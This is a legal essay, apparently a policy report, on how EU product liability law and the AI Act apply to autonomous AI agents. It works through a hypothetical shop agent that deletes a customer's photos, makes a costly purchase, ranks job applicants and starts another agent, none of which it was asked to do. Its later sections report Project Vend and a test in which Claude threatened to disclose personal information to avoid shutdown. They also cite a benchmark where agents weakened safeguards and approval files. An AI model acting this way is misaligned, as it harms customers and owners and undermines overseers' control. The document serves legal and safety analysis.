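The deletion might have happened this way. By day 26 the shop's online storage was almost full, and the agent needed space for images for a new promotion. It listed the largest folders, found one with photos from an order completed in spring, checked that the customer had paid, and deleted it. The customer had emailed the shop to ask it to keep the photos for an album. An employee might have taken any of these steps on an ordinary day.

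No court has yet applied the new directive to an agent, so it is unclear whether this one was defective. The software company would argue that nothing malfunctioned. The owner had given the agent permission to delete files, and clearing out finished orders is sensible. The agent made an error of judgement, and if it clears folders correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, it may well do better than most employees. The directive does not settle whether a court should compare an agent with a person, with rival agents, or with conventional software that deletes files only when its user tells it to.

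Article 7 applies to the product as a whole, so the customer does not need to identify a defective step. She can argue that the public is entitled to expect software not to permanently destroy other people's files without some check. The agent could have asked for confirmation or moved the folder to a recycle bin for 30 days. Both safeguards are inexpensive and familiar, and the AEPD already recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes anything.

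This argument treats a bad plan as a bad design. It works well when the harm depends on one irreversible act, but is weaker when the harm builds up gradually. For example, a household agent with the goal of cutting bills might lower the heating in January while the family is away, move a plumber's visit to a cheaper week, and mute a damp sensor that has raised several false alarms. A pipe then freezes, bursts and floods the house. A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would have stopped none of the agent's actions, because each was ordinary and reversible.

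The family would have to argue that a safe agent keeps track of the combined effect of its actions. Recital 32 supports this argument, because it refers to a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent "hazardous product behaviour", and behaviour can extend over weeks. But the family has no technical standard for such tracking to point to, and no rival product that does it reliably, so a court may hesitate to find that the public was entitled to expect it.

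The same difficulty limits the use of Recital 30, which allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of an agent may run the same model, so a customer who proved that the agent lacked a safeguard would make later claims easier. But if the bad plan grew out of 25 days of emails and notes in one shop, other copies do not share that history.

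### Which losses count: the photos and the unsold stock

Article 6 provides compensation for only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

Family photos are close to the standard example of private data. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch news article about the new rules, opens with an app that wipes a user's photo library. National laws also used to exclude small claims for property damage, but Januschewsky notes that the new rules remove a €500 deduction for damaged property.

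The customer's compensation would depend on whether she can recover the files. If she still has the originals on her phone, she has probably suffered no material loss, because Recital 20 recognises none where the victim can retrieve the data at no cost. If a specialist can recover the files, she can claim the fee. If they are permanently lost, her loss is mainly emotional, because a christening photo has almost no market value. The directive leaves compensation for emotional loss to national law, and Reed Smith notes that the outcome may continue to vary between countries.

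The software company might also argue that the photos were not private data. The exclusion covers data used for professional purposes "even if not exclusively so", and the shop held these copies to print them for money. The customer would reply that her photos do not become business records when she hands them to a printer. Her reading seems better, since otherwise almost anything a person stores with a company could lose protection, but the wording does not settle the point. The rule for physical property is more generous, because it covers a laptop that its owner uses for both home and work, whereas the data rule excludes a folder used for both.

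The stock that the agent bought on day 8 for €3,200 is a much weaker case. Only natural persons can claim, so if the shop is a company, it has no claim. A sole trader is a natural person, but the agent did not injure her or damage anything she owned. The stock arrived in good condition, but there was no demand for it. Recital 24 excludes such "pure economic loss", meaning loss of money that does not follow from injury or damage. Even if the agent had ruined the stock, the directive would exclude the loss because the stock was business property.

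A consumer whose shopping agent wasted €3,200 could not recover the money under the directive either, because her loss would also be purely financial. The directive covers financial loss only when it results from one of the three kinds of damage, for example when an injured freelancer cannot work.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on what the directive will cost companies that sell agents, makes the same distinction. The seller is liable without fault for injuries and destroyed private data, but not for lost money. The article gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

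The typical harm from a commercial agent is lost money. Nannini and colleagues list agents for customer service, recruitment, coding, accounting, sales and research among the common types. Errors by such agents usually lead to a mistaken refund, a rejected applicant, a failed software release or a payment to the wrong supplier. Recital 24 also excludes discrimination and privacy infringements as grounds for a claim, so neither ranking applicants on day 14 nor using order histories on day 3 would qualify. The directive suits agents that control cars, heating or medical equipment much better than agents that do office work.

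To recover the €3,200, the shop would have to rely mainly on its contract with the software company. The company can often use that contract to limit what it owes, within the bounds of national law, but Article 15 makes any such limit ineffective against an injured person, such as the customer who lost her photos.

### Proving a claim when nobody can repeat the run

Under Article 10, the customer has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. She might ask an expert to test an ordinary product, but testing an agent may give a different result each time.

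Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, explain that chance affects both an agent's intermediate steps and its final output. In their example, two researchers ask OpenAI's DeepResearch to analyse climate policy. One might receive a report built on economic models and the other a report on political feasibility, because the system happened to find different journals. In the shop, the agent's record, the storage folders and the suppliers' websites will also have changed since day 26. The software company may also have replaced the model.

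The customer first needs evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. An email in which the shop admitted that its agent had cleared her folder would probably be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a month of machine-readable logs. Recital 42 extends disclosure to new documents that the company has to compile from what it holds. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government accepts that this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

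However, Article 9 applies to the defendant, and the shop may hold the best record of what the agent did. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the customer sues only the software company, she may still need a separate order against the shop.

Several rebuttable presumptions help the claimant. If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the agent was defective. This does not help if the company never kept a log, since Article 9 covers only evidence the company has. A company could therefore gain by recording less. The directive limits this incentive only where another law requires a product to keep logs, because the lack of a required logging function itself leads to a presumption of defect.

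The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, such as a glass bottle exploding. A missing folder may look just as obvious to the customer, but agents are meant to delete folders sometimes, so the company would dispute that the agent had malfunctioned. She would have a stronger case if the log showed that the agent had read her request to keep the photos a minute before it deleted them.

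Article 10(4) is probably the most useful for claims about agents. It applies where the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and does not require her to explain how the AI system works.

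Suppose her expert restores the agent's record as it was on day 26 and runs the agent 200 times, and it deletes the folder in six runs. The test shows that the agent sometimes deletes folders like hers without any check, though it cannot show why the agent deleted her folder originally. Together with the missing recycle bin, this could make a defect likely. The causal link would then be fairly easy to establish, because the court presumes it when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

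An unrepeatable run can therefore help the customer. It is a good reason to find that full proof would be excessively difficult, and the company cannot repeat the run to rebut the presumption either. When a job applicant seeks an explanation under the GDPR, however, the same problem mainly helps the company.

The presumptions make facts easier to prove, but they do not set the standard of safety an agent must meet. Even if the family with the flooded house had a perfect log of everything their agent did, they would still have to persuade a court that a safe agent would have noticed the danger in the combination, and Article 10 offers little help there.

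An expert's 200 test runs could easily cost more than the photos are worth in law, so people with small losses may depend on a consumer organisation that can sue for many of them together. The threshold for help with proof may also differ between countries. Reed Smith finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether it allows this.

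### The defence that the defect came later

Article 11 allows a manufacturer to escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence is reasonable for a ladder that rusts in its owner's garden, but for an agent it could have defeated almost every claim. The company would show that the agent passed its tests on day 1 and blame whatever happened afterwards on the notes, emails and accounts the agent gathered in the shop.

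Article 11(2) prevents most of this. The defence fails if the defect results from software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification that is within the manufacturer's control. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms. A company that hosts an agent and can update it will therefore struggle to use runtime behavioural drift as a defence.

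The rule is less clear about things an agent acquires for itself. On day 20 the shop's agent started a second agent from another firm. Suppose the second agent had deleted the photos. A connected component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to the connection, but under Recital 18 the manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection possible or failing to prohibit it. The drafters seem to have imagined a user who connects another company's device. In the shop, the manufacturer's own product chose the second agent, and no person made the connection.

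The customer would do better to argue that the first agent was defective because it gave unfamiliar software access to her photos. The manufacturer does control the first agent, so the defence would fail.

The company could not reduce her compensation by blaming the shop for granting the agent too many permissions. Article 13 rules out a reduction where a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. Compensation can be reduced if the injured person was herself at fault, and the company might argue that she should have kept copies. Liability under the directive normally ends ten years after the product's release, though a substantial modification starts a new period.

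### Fault law and the problem of foresight

People whose losses the directive doesn't cover have to rely on contract or national fault law, which usually requires them to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this care as covering the choice of data, training, testing and deployment. The customer could also bring a fault claim against the shop, for instance because its owner gave an agent access to the only copies of her photos and made no back-up.

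In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove through presumptions of causation and duties to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The withdrawal matters for agents because fault law can cover some losses that product liability excludes, such as those of an applicant who suffers discrimination, and claimants under fault law will not get the help that Articles 9 and 10 provide.

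Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply does not meet the objection, because the Act aims to prevent harm and is not a general system of compensation. Chambers observes that it leaves gaps for product liability and national law to fill.

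Even with help on proof, a fault claim might fail because nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Andrew Selbst made an early version of this argument in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). In Reed and colleagues' summary, people cannot foresee many, perhaps most, AI errors unless the system is explainable or transparent. Reed and colleagues also cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argued in 2025 that it makes sense to hold people accountable only if they both know about a risk and can control it. The shop's owner controlled the agent's permissions but knew little about how it might fail, while the software company knew more about its failures but nothing about the shop's folders.

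One response is to treat an AI agent like a human agent the user has appointed. Reed and colleagues cite a draft statement on liability for AI harms in English private law for this comparison. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published the draft for consultation in January 2026. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison solves the problem, because responsibility for human agents and for machines also depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them.

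How serious the problem is depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Anyone who lets an agent delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, even if the owner could not have predicted that it would delete this customer's folder on day 26. English courts generally require foresight of the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. As reports of agents' mistakes accumulate, companies will find it harder to say they were surprised. Selbst's argument seems strongest for cases like the flooded house, where even the kind of danger becomes apparent only once the steps are put together.

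Strict liability answers this more directly because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular step. The customer has to show that the agent was unsafe, but not what the software company knew or could have guessed about her folder. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is a reason to make the manufacturer responsible. The directive's preamble supports this in its rule on unexpected behaviour and in Recital 2, which calls liability without fault the "sole means" of adequately addressing how to share technological risk fairly.

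Foreseeability still matters in a few places. Courts consider the foreseeable use of a product and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Article 11 also contains the "development risk defence", which protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Agents are already well known to take unexpected steps, so the lack of a safeguard against permanent deletion is easy to discover. The defence might be more likely to succeed if the defect was a previously unknown interaction between two agents from different firms.

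That outcome would also depend on the country. Finland excludes the development risk defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for the same agent in Finland but not in Germany.

The reply from strict liability works for the photos and the flooded house, because the directive covers those losses, but not for the shop that spent €3,200 on unsellable stock. In a claim outside its contract, the shop would still have to show that someone at the software company should have foreseen such purchases and guarded against them. Even then, many national laws restrict claims for purely financial loss.

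## The AI Act's risk tiers: classifying an agent by its intended purpose

Product liability and fault law apply after an agent has caused a loss. The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, so it places most of its duties on providers before anyone uses the system. Those duties depend on the system's risk tier, which the provider normally works out itself by comparing the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in the Act. This is easy for software that only sorts CVs, but much harder for an agent that can do almost any office task.

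### The tiers and their dates

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices. It allows high-risk systems but subjects them to its main requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems that deal with people or generate content must meet transparency rules, so a customer who exchanges emails with the photo shop's agent should learn that she is not writing to a person. The Act sets no rules for most other systems.

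| Tier | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for "nudification" apps) |
| High-risk, listed uses | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | Safety components in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for some older systems |
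| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific duties |

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

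Today, a shop whose agent ranks job applicants therefore has to comply with the GDPR but has no duties under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. To see how the Act will work, suppose the shop's thirty days fall in early 2028.

### How a provider classifies its system

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist for companies, sets out the procedure:

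1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or such a product itself? If so, and if that product needs an independent safety assessment, Article 6(1) makes the system high-risk.
4. Does its purpose include one of the uses listed in Annex III? If so, Article 6(2) makes it high-risk.
5. Does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) take it out again?
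6. Did the system reach the market before the rules began to apply?

An office agent's risk tier depends almost entirely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider describes in its own materials, including the context and conditions of use. The Act distinguishes it from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse. But Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) points out that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose, so it does not move a system into the high-risk tier.

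Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a specific use listed under one of these areas. Under employment, the listed uses include recruiting or selecting people, in particular by placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

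The most detailed account of the procedure is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May. It explains the four grounds on which a provider can exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise cover:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A system might sort school applications by the grade each child is applying for.
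- **Improving finished human work.** A system might flag contradictions in a completed report without changing its conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system might find that a teacher has marked inconsistently, provided that it does not replace or influence the marks without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** A system might find the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim without assessing the claim.

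Meeting one of the four exemption grounds is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system is low-risk. The Commission wants all four read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

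None of them is available if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting which people will make good employees is profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before releasing the system and register it in an EU database. The provider doesn't need prior approval, but national market surveillance authorities, which enforce much of the Act, can later re-examine the decision, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalize it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

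### Day 14 under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells the shop's agent as a general assistant for small businesses, and on day 14 the agent ranks the 60 job applicants and invites the top five.

If recruitment is part of the agent's intended purpose, the system is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview, which is almost exactly what the shop's agent did. None of the four exemptions would apply. Ranking people involves a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a particular applicant goes beyond a preparatory task. The agent also seems to have profiled the applicants, which alone would rule out all four.

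The owner's interviews with the top five do not affect the tier. The Commission's draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the list, because it does not change the system's purpose. A human role can matter to an exemption, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the shop could argue that a human had made the decision about those five.

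Some of the agent's other work on day 14 would be exempt if a separate system did it. The draft exempts systems that only acknowledge applications, schedule interviews or organise CVs in a searchable database. It also exempts a system that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen, but treats the system as high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself. An agent with only a sales goal will usually have to work them out, since nobody has told it what the job requires. Exemptions therefore become harder to use as users leave more of the task to the agent.

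All this assumes that recruitment was part of the intended purpose. Whether the shop's agent is high-risk depends on whether a provider can avoid that status just by describing an agent's purpose in other terms, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this question as unsettled.

If the provider's description determines the agent's intended purpose, the agent may not be high-risk. Suppose the provider's website, manual and contract all describe an agent for sales, stock and customer emails. The provider has to classify the agent before selling it, and recruitment was not part of its purpose then. The classification was correct at the time, and nothing the agent does on day 14 changes it. The 60 applicants keep their rights under the GDPR, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would not have required anyone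 to test the ranking for bias.

If actual use determines the tier, the agent becomes high-risk on day 14. That would suit the applicants better, but the provider should have met the high-risk requirements before release, and it is too late to do so. Two shops could run identical software with only one copy classed as high-risk, and the provider might find out only when an applicant complained. To be safe, the provider would have to prepare every agent for every listed use, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims.

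Actual use could still be evidence of the intended purpose. If hundreds of shops used the agent for hiring and the provider's support staff helped them do it, an authority could reasonably doubt that the provider meant to exclude recruitment.

DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user determines the specific use of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and therefore defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". However, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can become its provider under the Act.

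The argument fits a manager who pastes 60 CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking, but not the photo shop owner, who asked for higher sales and never mentioned hiring. Neither she nor the provider chose recruitment as a use. The Act's definition of misuse doesn't describe the case well either, because the agent reached recruitment through its own plan. Even if giving an agent a broad goal counts as foreseeable human behaviour, and what follows as foreseeable misuse, the agent would stay in the lower tier because misuse does not make a system high-risk.

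### The Commission's answers

The European Commission does not think agents need a category of their own. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The rules for models and systems therefore both apply. The Commission adds that its thinking about agents is "only preliminary" and that it will consider further strategies if necessary.

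This settles whether the Act covers agents, which few of the critics dispute, but not which tier an agent belongs to. The draft guidelines address the question of tier in two places.

The more important passage is paragraph 12, on systems with many purposes. It applies when a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, without consistently restricting what customers may do with it or ruling out high-risk uses. Such uses then count as part of its intended purpose, especially if the system is capable of them and the provider could reasonably foresee them. A bare statement that the provider excludes high-risk uses is not enough if its examples or marketing promote them. The result for the shop's agent would depend on how the company sold it:

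- The company advertises "an assistant for anything your business needs" and sets no limits. Recruitment is an obvious business need and the agent can do it, so the agent is high-risk.
- The terms of service prohibit use in hiring, but a video on the company's website shows the agent shortlisting applicants. The agent is still high-risk.
- Every document limits the agent to sales, stock and customer service and clearly excludes recruitment. The agent is not high-risk, although it could rank applicants just as well as in the other two cases.

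Under this approach, classification still depends on what the provider says about the system, but authorities read all of the provider's statements together, and silence about high-risk uses counts against the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the passage as "much-needed clarity" and read it as making general-purpose systems high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all relevant materials.

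The passage also treats foreseeable use in two different ways. If a provider says nothing about recruitment, customers' foreseeable use of the agent for recruitment helps make it part of the intended purpose. If the provider consistently excludes recruitment, the same use becomes misuse and falls outside that purpose. The agent and its customers may be the same in both cases, so job applicants' protection depends on how well the provider drafted its documents.

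The other passage, paragraph 75 of the draft, treats several AI systems as one system when they together influence a decision about an individual. It expressly includes agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". A provider could not escape the high-risk rules by having one agent extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the vacancy and a third arrange the list, because the agents together rank people, even though each task might look procedural or preparatory in isolation.

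Paragraph 75 is a good answer to the objection that the Act addresses only single operations or outputs. It requires the provider to consider a chain of actions as a whole, and parts of the chain lose exemptions they might have had separately. But it applies only if the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. It therefore covers a recruitment system that a provider has split into harmless-looking parts, but not a sales agent that assembles a recruitment process from its browser, email and notes, unless recruitment was already part of the agent's intended purpose.

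Neither passage is final. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, nevertheless calls the draft the best available guide to how authorities will act. The Commission's advisers have only begun to consider agents separately. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that groups at a 16 November meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents or AI companions as possible subjects for the Forum's future work.

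### Does the draft close the gap?

Companies found classification difficult before agents became common. In 2023 appliedAI, a German AI initiative, reviewed 106 uses of AI in companies and could not clearly classify about 40% of them. It used a draft of the Act that predated the final list and exemptions, so the figure does not show how many systems are unclear now. The Commission's long lists of examples should settle many ordinary cases.

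Agents raise a different problem, because a company may know exactly what the list means and still not know what its agent will do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the unstated assumptions that providers can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each company's role will be clear. They accept that these assumptions might work for many conventional systems but call them brittle for agents that act and adapt on their own.

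Osmond and Jego criticize the Act's concepts for dating from single-output systems, which raises a similar concern about intended purpose. The concept suits those systems well. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring program can expect a bank to use the scores to decide on loans. An agent's provider knows which tools it has supplied, but the agent's use emerges while it is working.

The draft guidelines address part of this criticism. Before they appeared, a provider could hope to sell an agent for "any task" and avoid high-risk status by never mentioning recruitment. If the final guidelines keep paragraph 12 and courts accept it, such a provider will have to either set real limits on the agent's use in its materials or comply with the high-risk rules.

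The opposite objection is that the Commission has made nearly every general agent high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte say that the Commission considerably expands the obligations for general-purpose systems. An agent with a browser and email could screen job applicants, assess borrowers and mark exams. If its provider advertised it for all office work, it could be high-risk on several grounds. The provider would then have to meet the requirements for uses with little in common, which few small companies could afford.

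But the draft does not make a system high-risk merely because it can perform a listed use. Under a footnote, a system for comparing business tenders stays outside the employment category even though it could evaluate a self-employed bidder, as long as it does not in practice select or reject the person rather than the bid. For the same reason, a coding agent that its provider sells only for coding should not be high-risk. The draft also leaves out tools that help job seekers tailor their CVs or find vacancies, because the candidate controls them and they operate outside the employer's selection process. The objection is fair only for agents whose providers advertise them as able to do everything.

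Even those providers can easily avoid high-risk classification. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to draft their promotional materials, contracts and instructions carefully and avoid language that promotes high-risk uses. Many general agents will probably come with a consistent list of excluded uses, which would leave far fewer of them in the high-risk tier than the wording of paragraph 12 suggests.

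This solution is weak because an exclusion in a document restricts the customer, not the agent. A manager who reads that the agent is not for recruitment can choose another tool. But the photo shop's owner could accept the same exclusion and give the agent a sales target, and on day 14 it might still rank the applicants. Under the draft, providers should describe the limits of use "clearly, concretely, and coherently", but the exclusion does not depend on whether the agent stays within them.

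The Commission could fix much of this in the final guidelines by accepting an exclusion only if the provider has also built it into the agent. For example, the agent might have to ask the owner before assessing any job applicant, or might have no access to the shop's applications folder. Osmond and Jego's own account of agents supports such a rule. If developers control what an agent can do, a developer that excludes recruitment should be able to do more than state the exclusion in writing. Such a block would be imperfect, because a CV can reach the agent in an ordinary email, but authorities could still test it, whereas at present they mainly compare documents.

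A stricter rule on exclusions would not help with risks that are missing from Annex III. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that no single bad output explains the failure in the first experiment, because the problems recurred throughout the agent's work.

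Running a shop is not a use listed in Annex III, even if an agent does it badly. If the provider of the vending machine's agent had sold it only for that purpose, the Act would have imposed few duties beyond transparency. Most of what happened in the photo shop, including the €3,200 order, the rented server, the second agent and the deleted photos, would not have made that agent high-risk either, under any reading of intended purpose. Annex III sorts systems by area of use, but much of an agent's risk comes from what it can spend, delete or start.

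The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses without a new law. Under Article 7, it must consider how autonomously a system acts when deciding whether to add a use. But a new use has to belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could add another kind of employment decision, for example, but it could not use this power to make an agent high-risk because it controls a company's bank account and can delete its files. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to do that.

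## The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems once an agent is running

Suppose the company behind the photo shop's agent advertised it as an assistant for anything a business needs. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment would then be part of its intended purpose, and the agent would be high-risk. Before selling it, the provider would have to carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this check itself for recruitment and most other listed uses. Some duties continue after the sale, so the Act may be able to cover an agent throughout a month of work.

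Some agents will be exempt from these duties at first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, states in its preamble that a type of system already on the market when the rules take effect need not comply as long as its design stays the same. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore rank job applicants for years without meeting the requirements. The notes and accounts it gathered in a shop would probably not count as a design change, but moving to a new model might.

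### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

An accuracy level only makes sense if someone can tell a right output from a wrong one, as they can with software that reads number plates. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single allocation is correct. Similarly, two sensible managers would rank the shop's 60 applicants differently. The consistency requirement adds little, because testers usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

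This objection applies equally to an ordinary program that scores CVs. A provider can still measure parts of the work, such as whether the agent reads an applicant's years of experience correctly, or whether changing only the name changes the score. But an agent can also pursue the right goal by unacceptable means. Anthropic tested this in a simulated company, where it gave its model Claude access to internal emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A test that measured only progress towards the goal would not have counted the threat as an error.

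The robustness requirement suits agents better. Article 15(4) requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. This could cover a supplier's faulty website, or customers who talk the agent into discounts. The Act's examples of robustness measures, backups and fail-safe plans, mainly deal with broken components. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 concentrates on biased outputs that are fed back as inputs. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that both changes in an agent's objectives and harm from long interactions remain largely out of scope. A court could read the general duty more widely than its examples, but providers have little guidance on what that would require.

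### Project Vend: how losses build up

Anthropic's vending machine experiment, Project Vend, is a useful test of these measures. Claude was supposed to make a profit, but after about a month the business had lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, besides selling the metal cubes below cost, Claude gave steep discounts when employees asked for them and did not detect that people were exploiting its pricing.

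Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system gave away the PlayStation and ordered live fish. The newspaper's headline gave the loss as "hundreds of dollars", less than the figure Gardhouse and colleagues give.

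The discounts in the first trial are good evidence of gradual failure. A shopkeeper may reasonably give one customer a discount, and only the running total shows that the business cannot afford them all. The metal cubes are weaker evidence, because each sale below cost was itself a mistake that comparing price with cost would have caught. At the newspaper, the free PlayStation alone probably accounted for much of the loss. Project Vend therefore shows that an agent can lose money without one decisive error, but also that checks on individual actions would have prevented some of the damage.

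The contrast between the two offices is more troubling for Article 15, because the same system did well among Anthropic's staff and badly among journalists. A customer could have learned little about how the system would perform in the second office from a figure measured in the first.

### Managing risks over the system's life

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale, and reduce all of these risks, preferably through design.

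But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms from emergent behaviour that providers do not foresee. They mention adaptive pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins.

The limit matters less for the photo shop. A provider can give an agent a recycle bin without predicting which folder it will delete, and can require approval for new accounts without predicting which service it will join. The test in Article 9(3) is whether design can reduce a risk, and restricting an agent's tools can reduce many risks that nobody has predicted in detail. The limit is more serious where several companies' systems interact to cause harm, as with the petrol stations, because no provider can redesign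 the others' software.

A greater obstacle is that Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The €3,200 of unsellable stock did not endanger anyone's health or safety, and it would be a stretch to call the owner's bad bargain a breach of her fundamental rights. Article 9 covers the ranking of applicants much more clearly than the spending.

### Testing a sequence instead of a request

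A provider that wants to find gradual risks has to test more than single requests. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this with 157 scripted scenarios, most between four and 20 turns long, in a simulated office where an agent can list, read and write files. A scenario typically begins with harmless tasks and later introduces a request that would weaken a safeguard or falsify a record. In 22 scenarios, every request is harmless, to test whether a model is simply refusing to work.

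The researchers scored what happened to the files and ignored what the agent wrote about its work. They ran each scenario once on each of nine models. Of 1,403 judged cases, 44.4% ended with a file in an unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. Scenarios about losing control of an AI system, such as those where the file set the approval rules for releasing a model, had the highest average rate of any type, at 93.3%, and no model had a rate below 70% on them.

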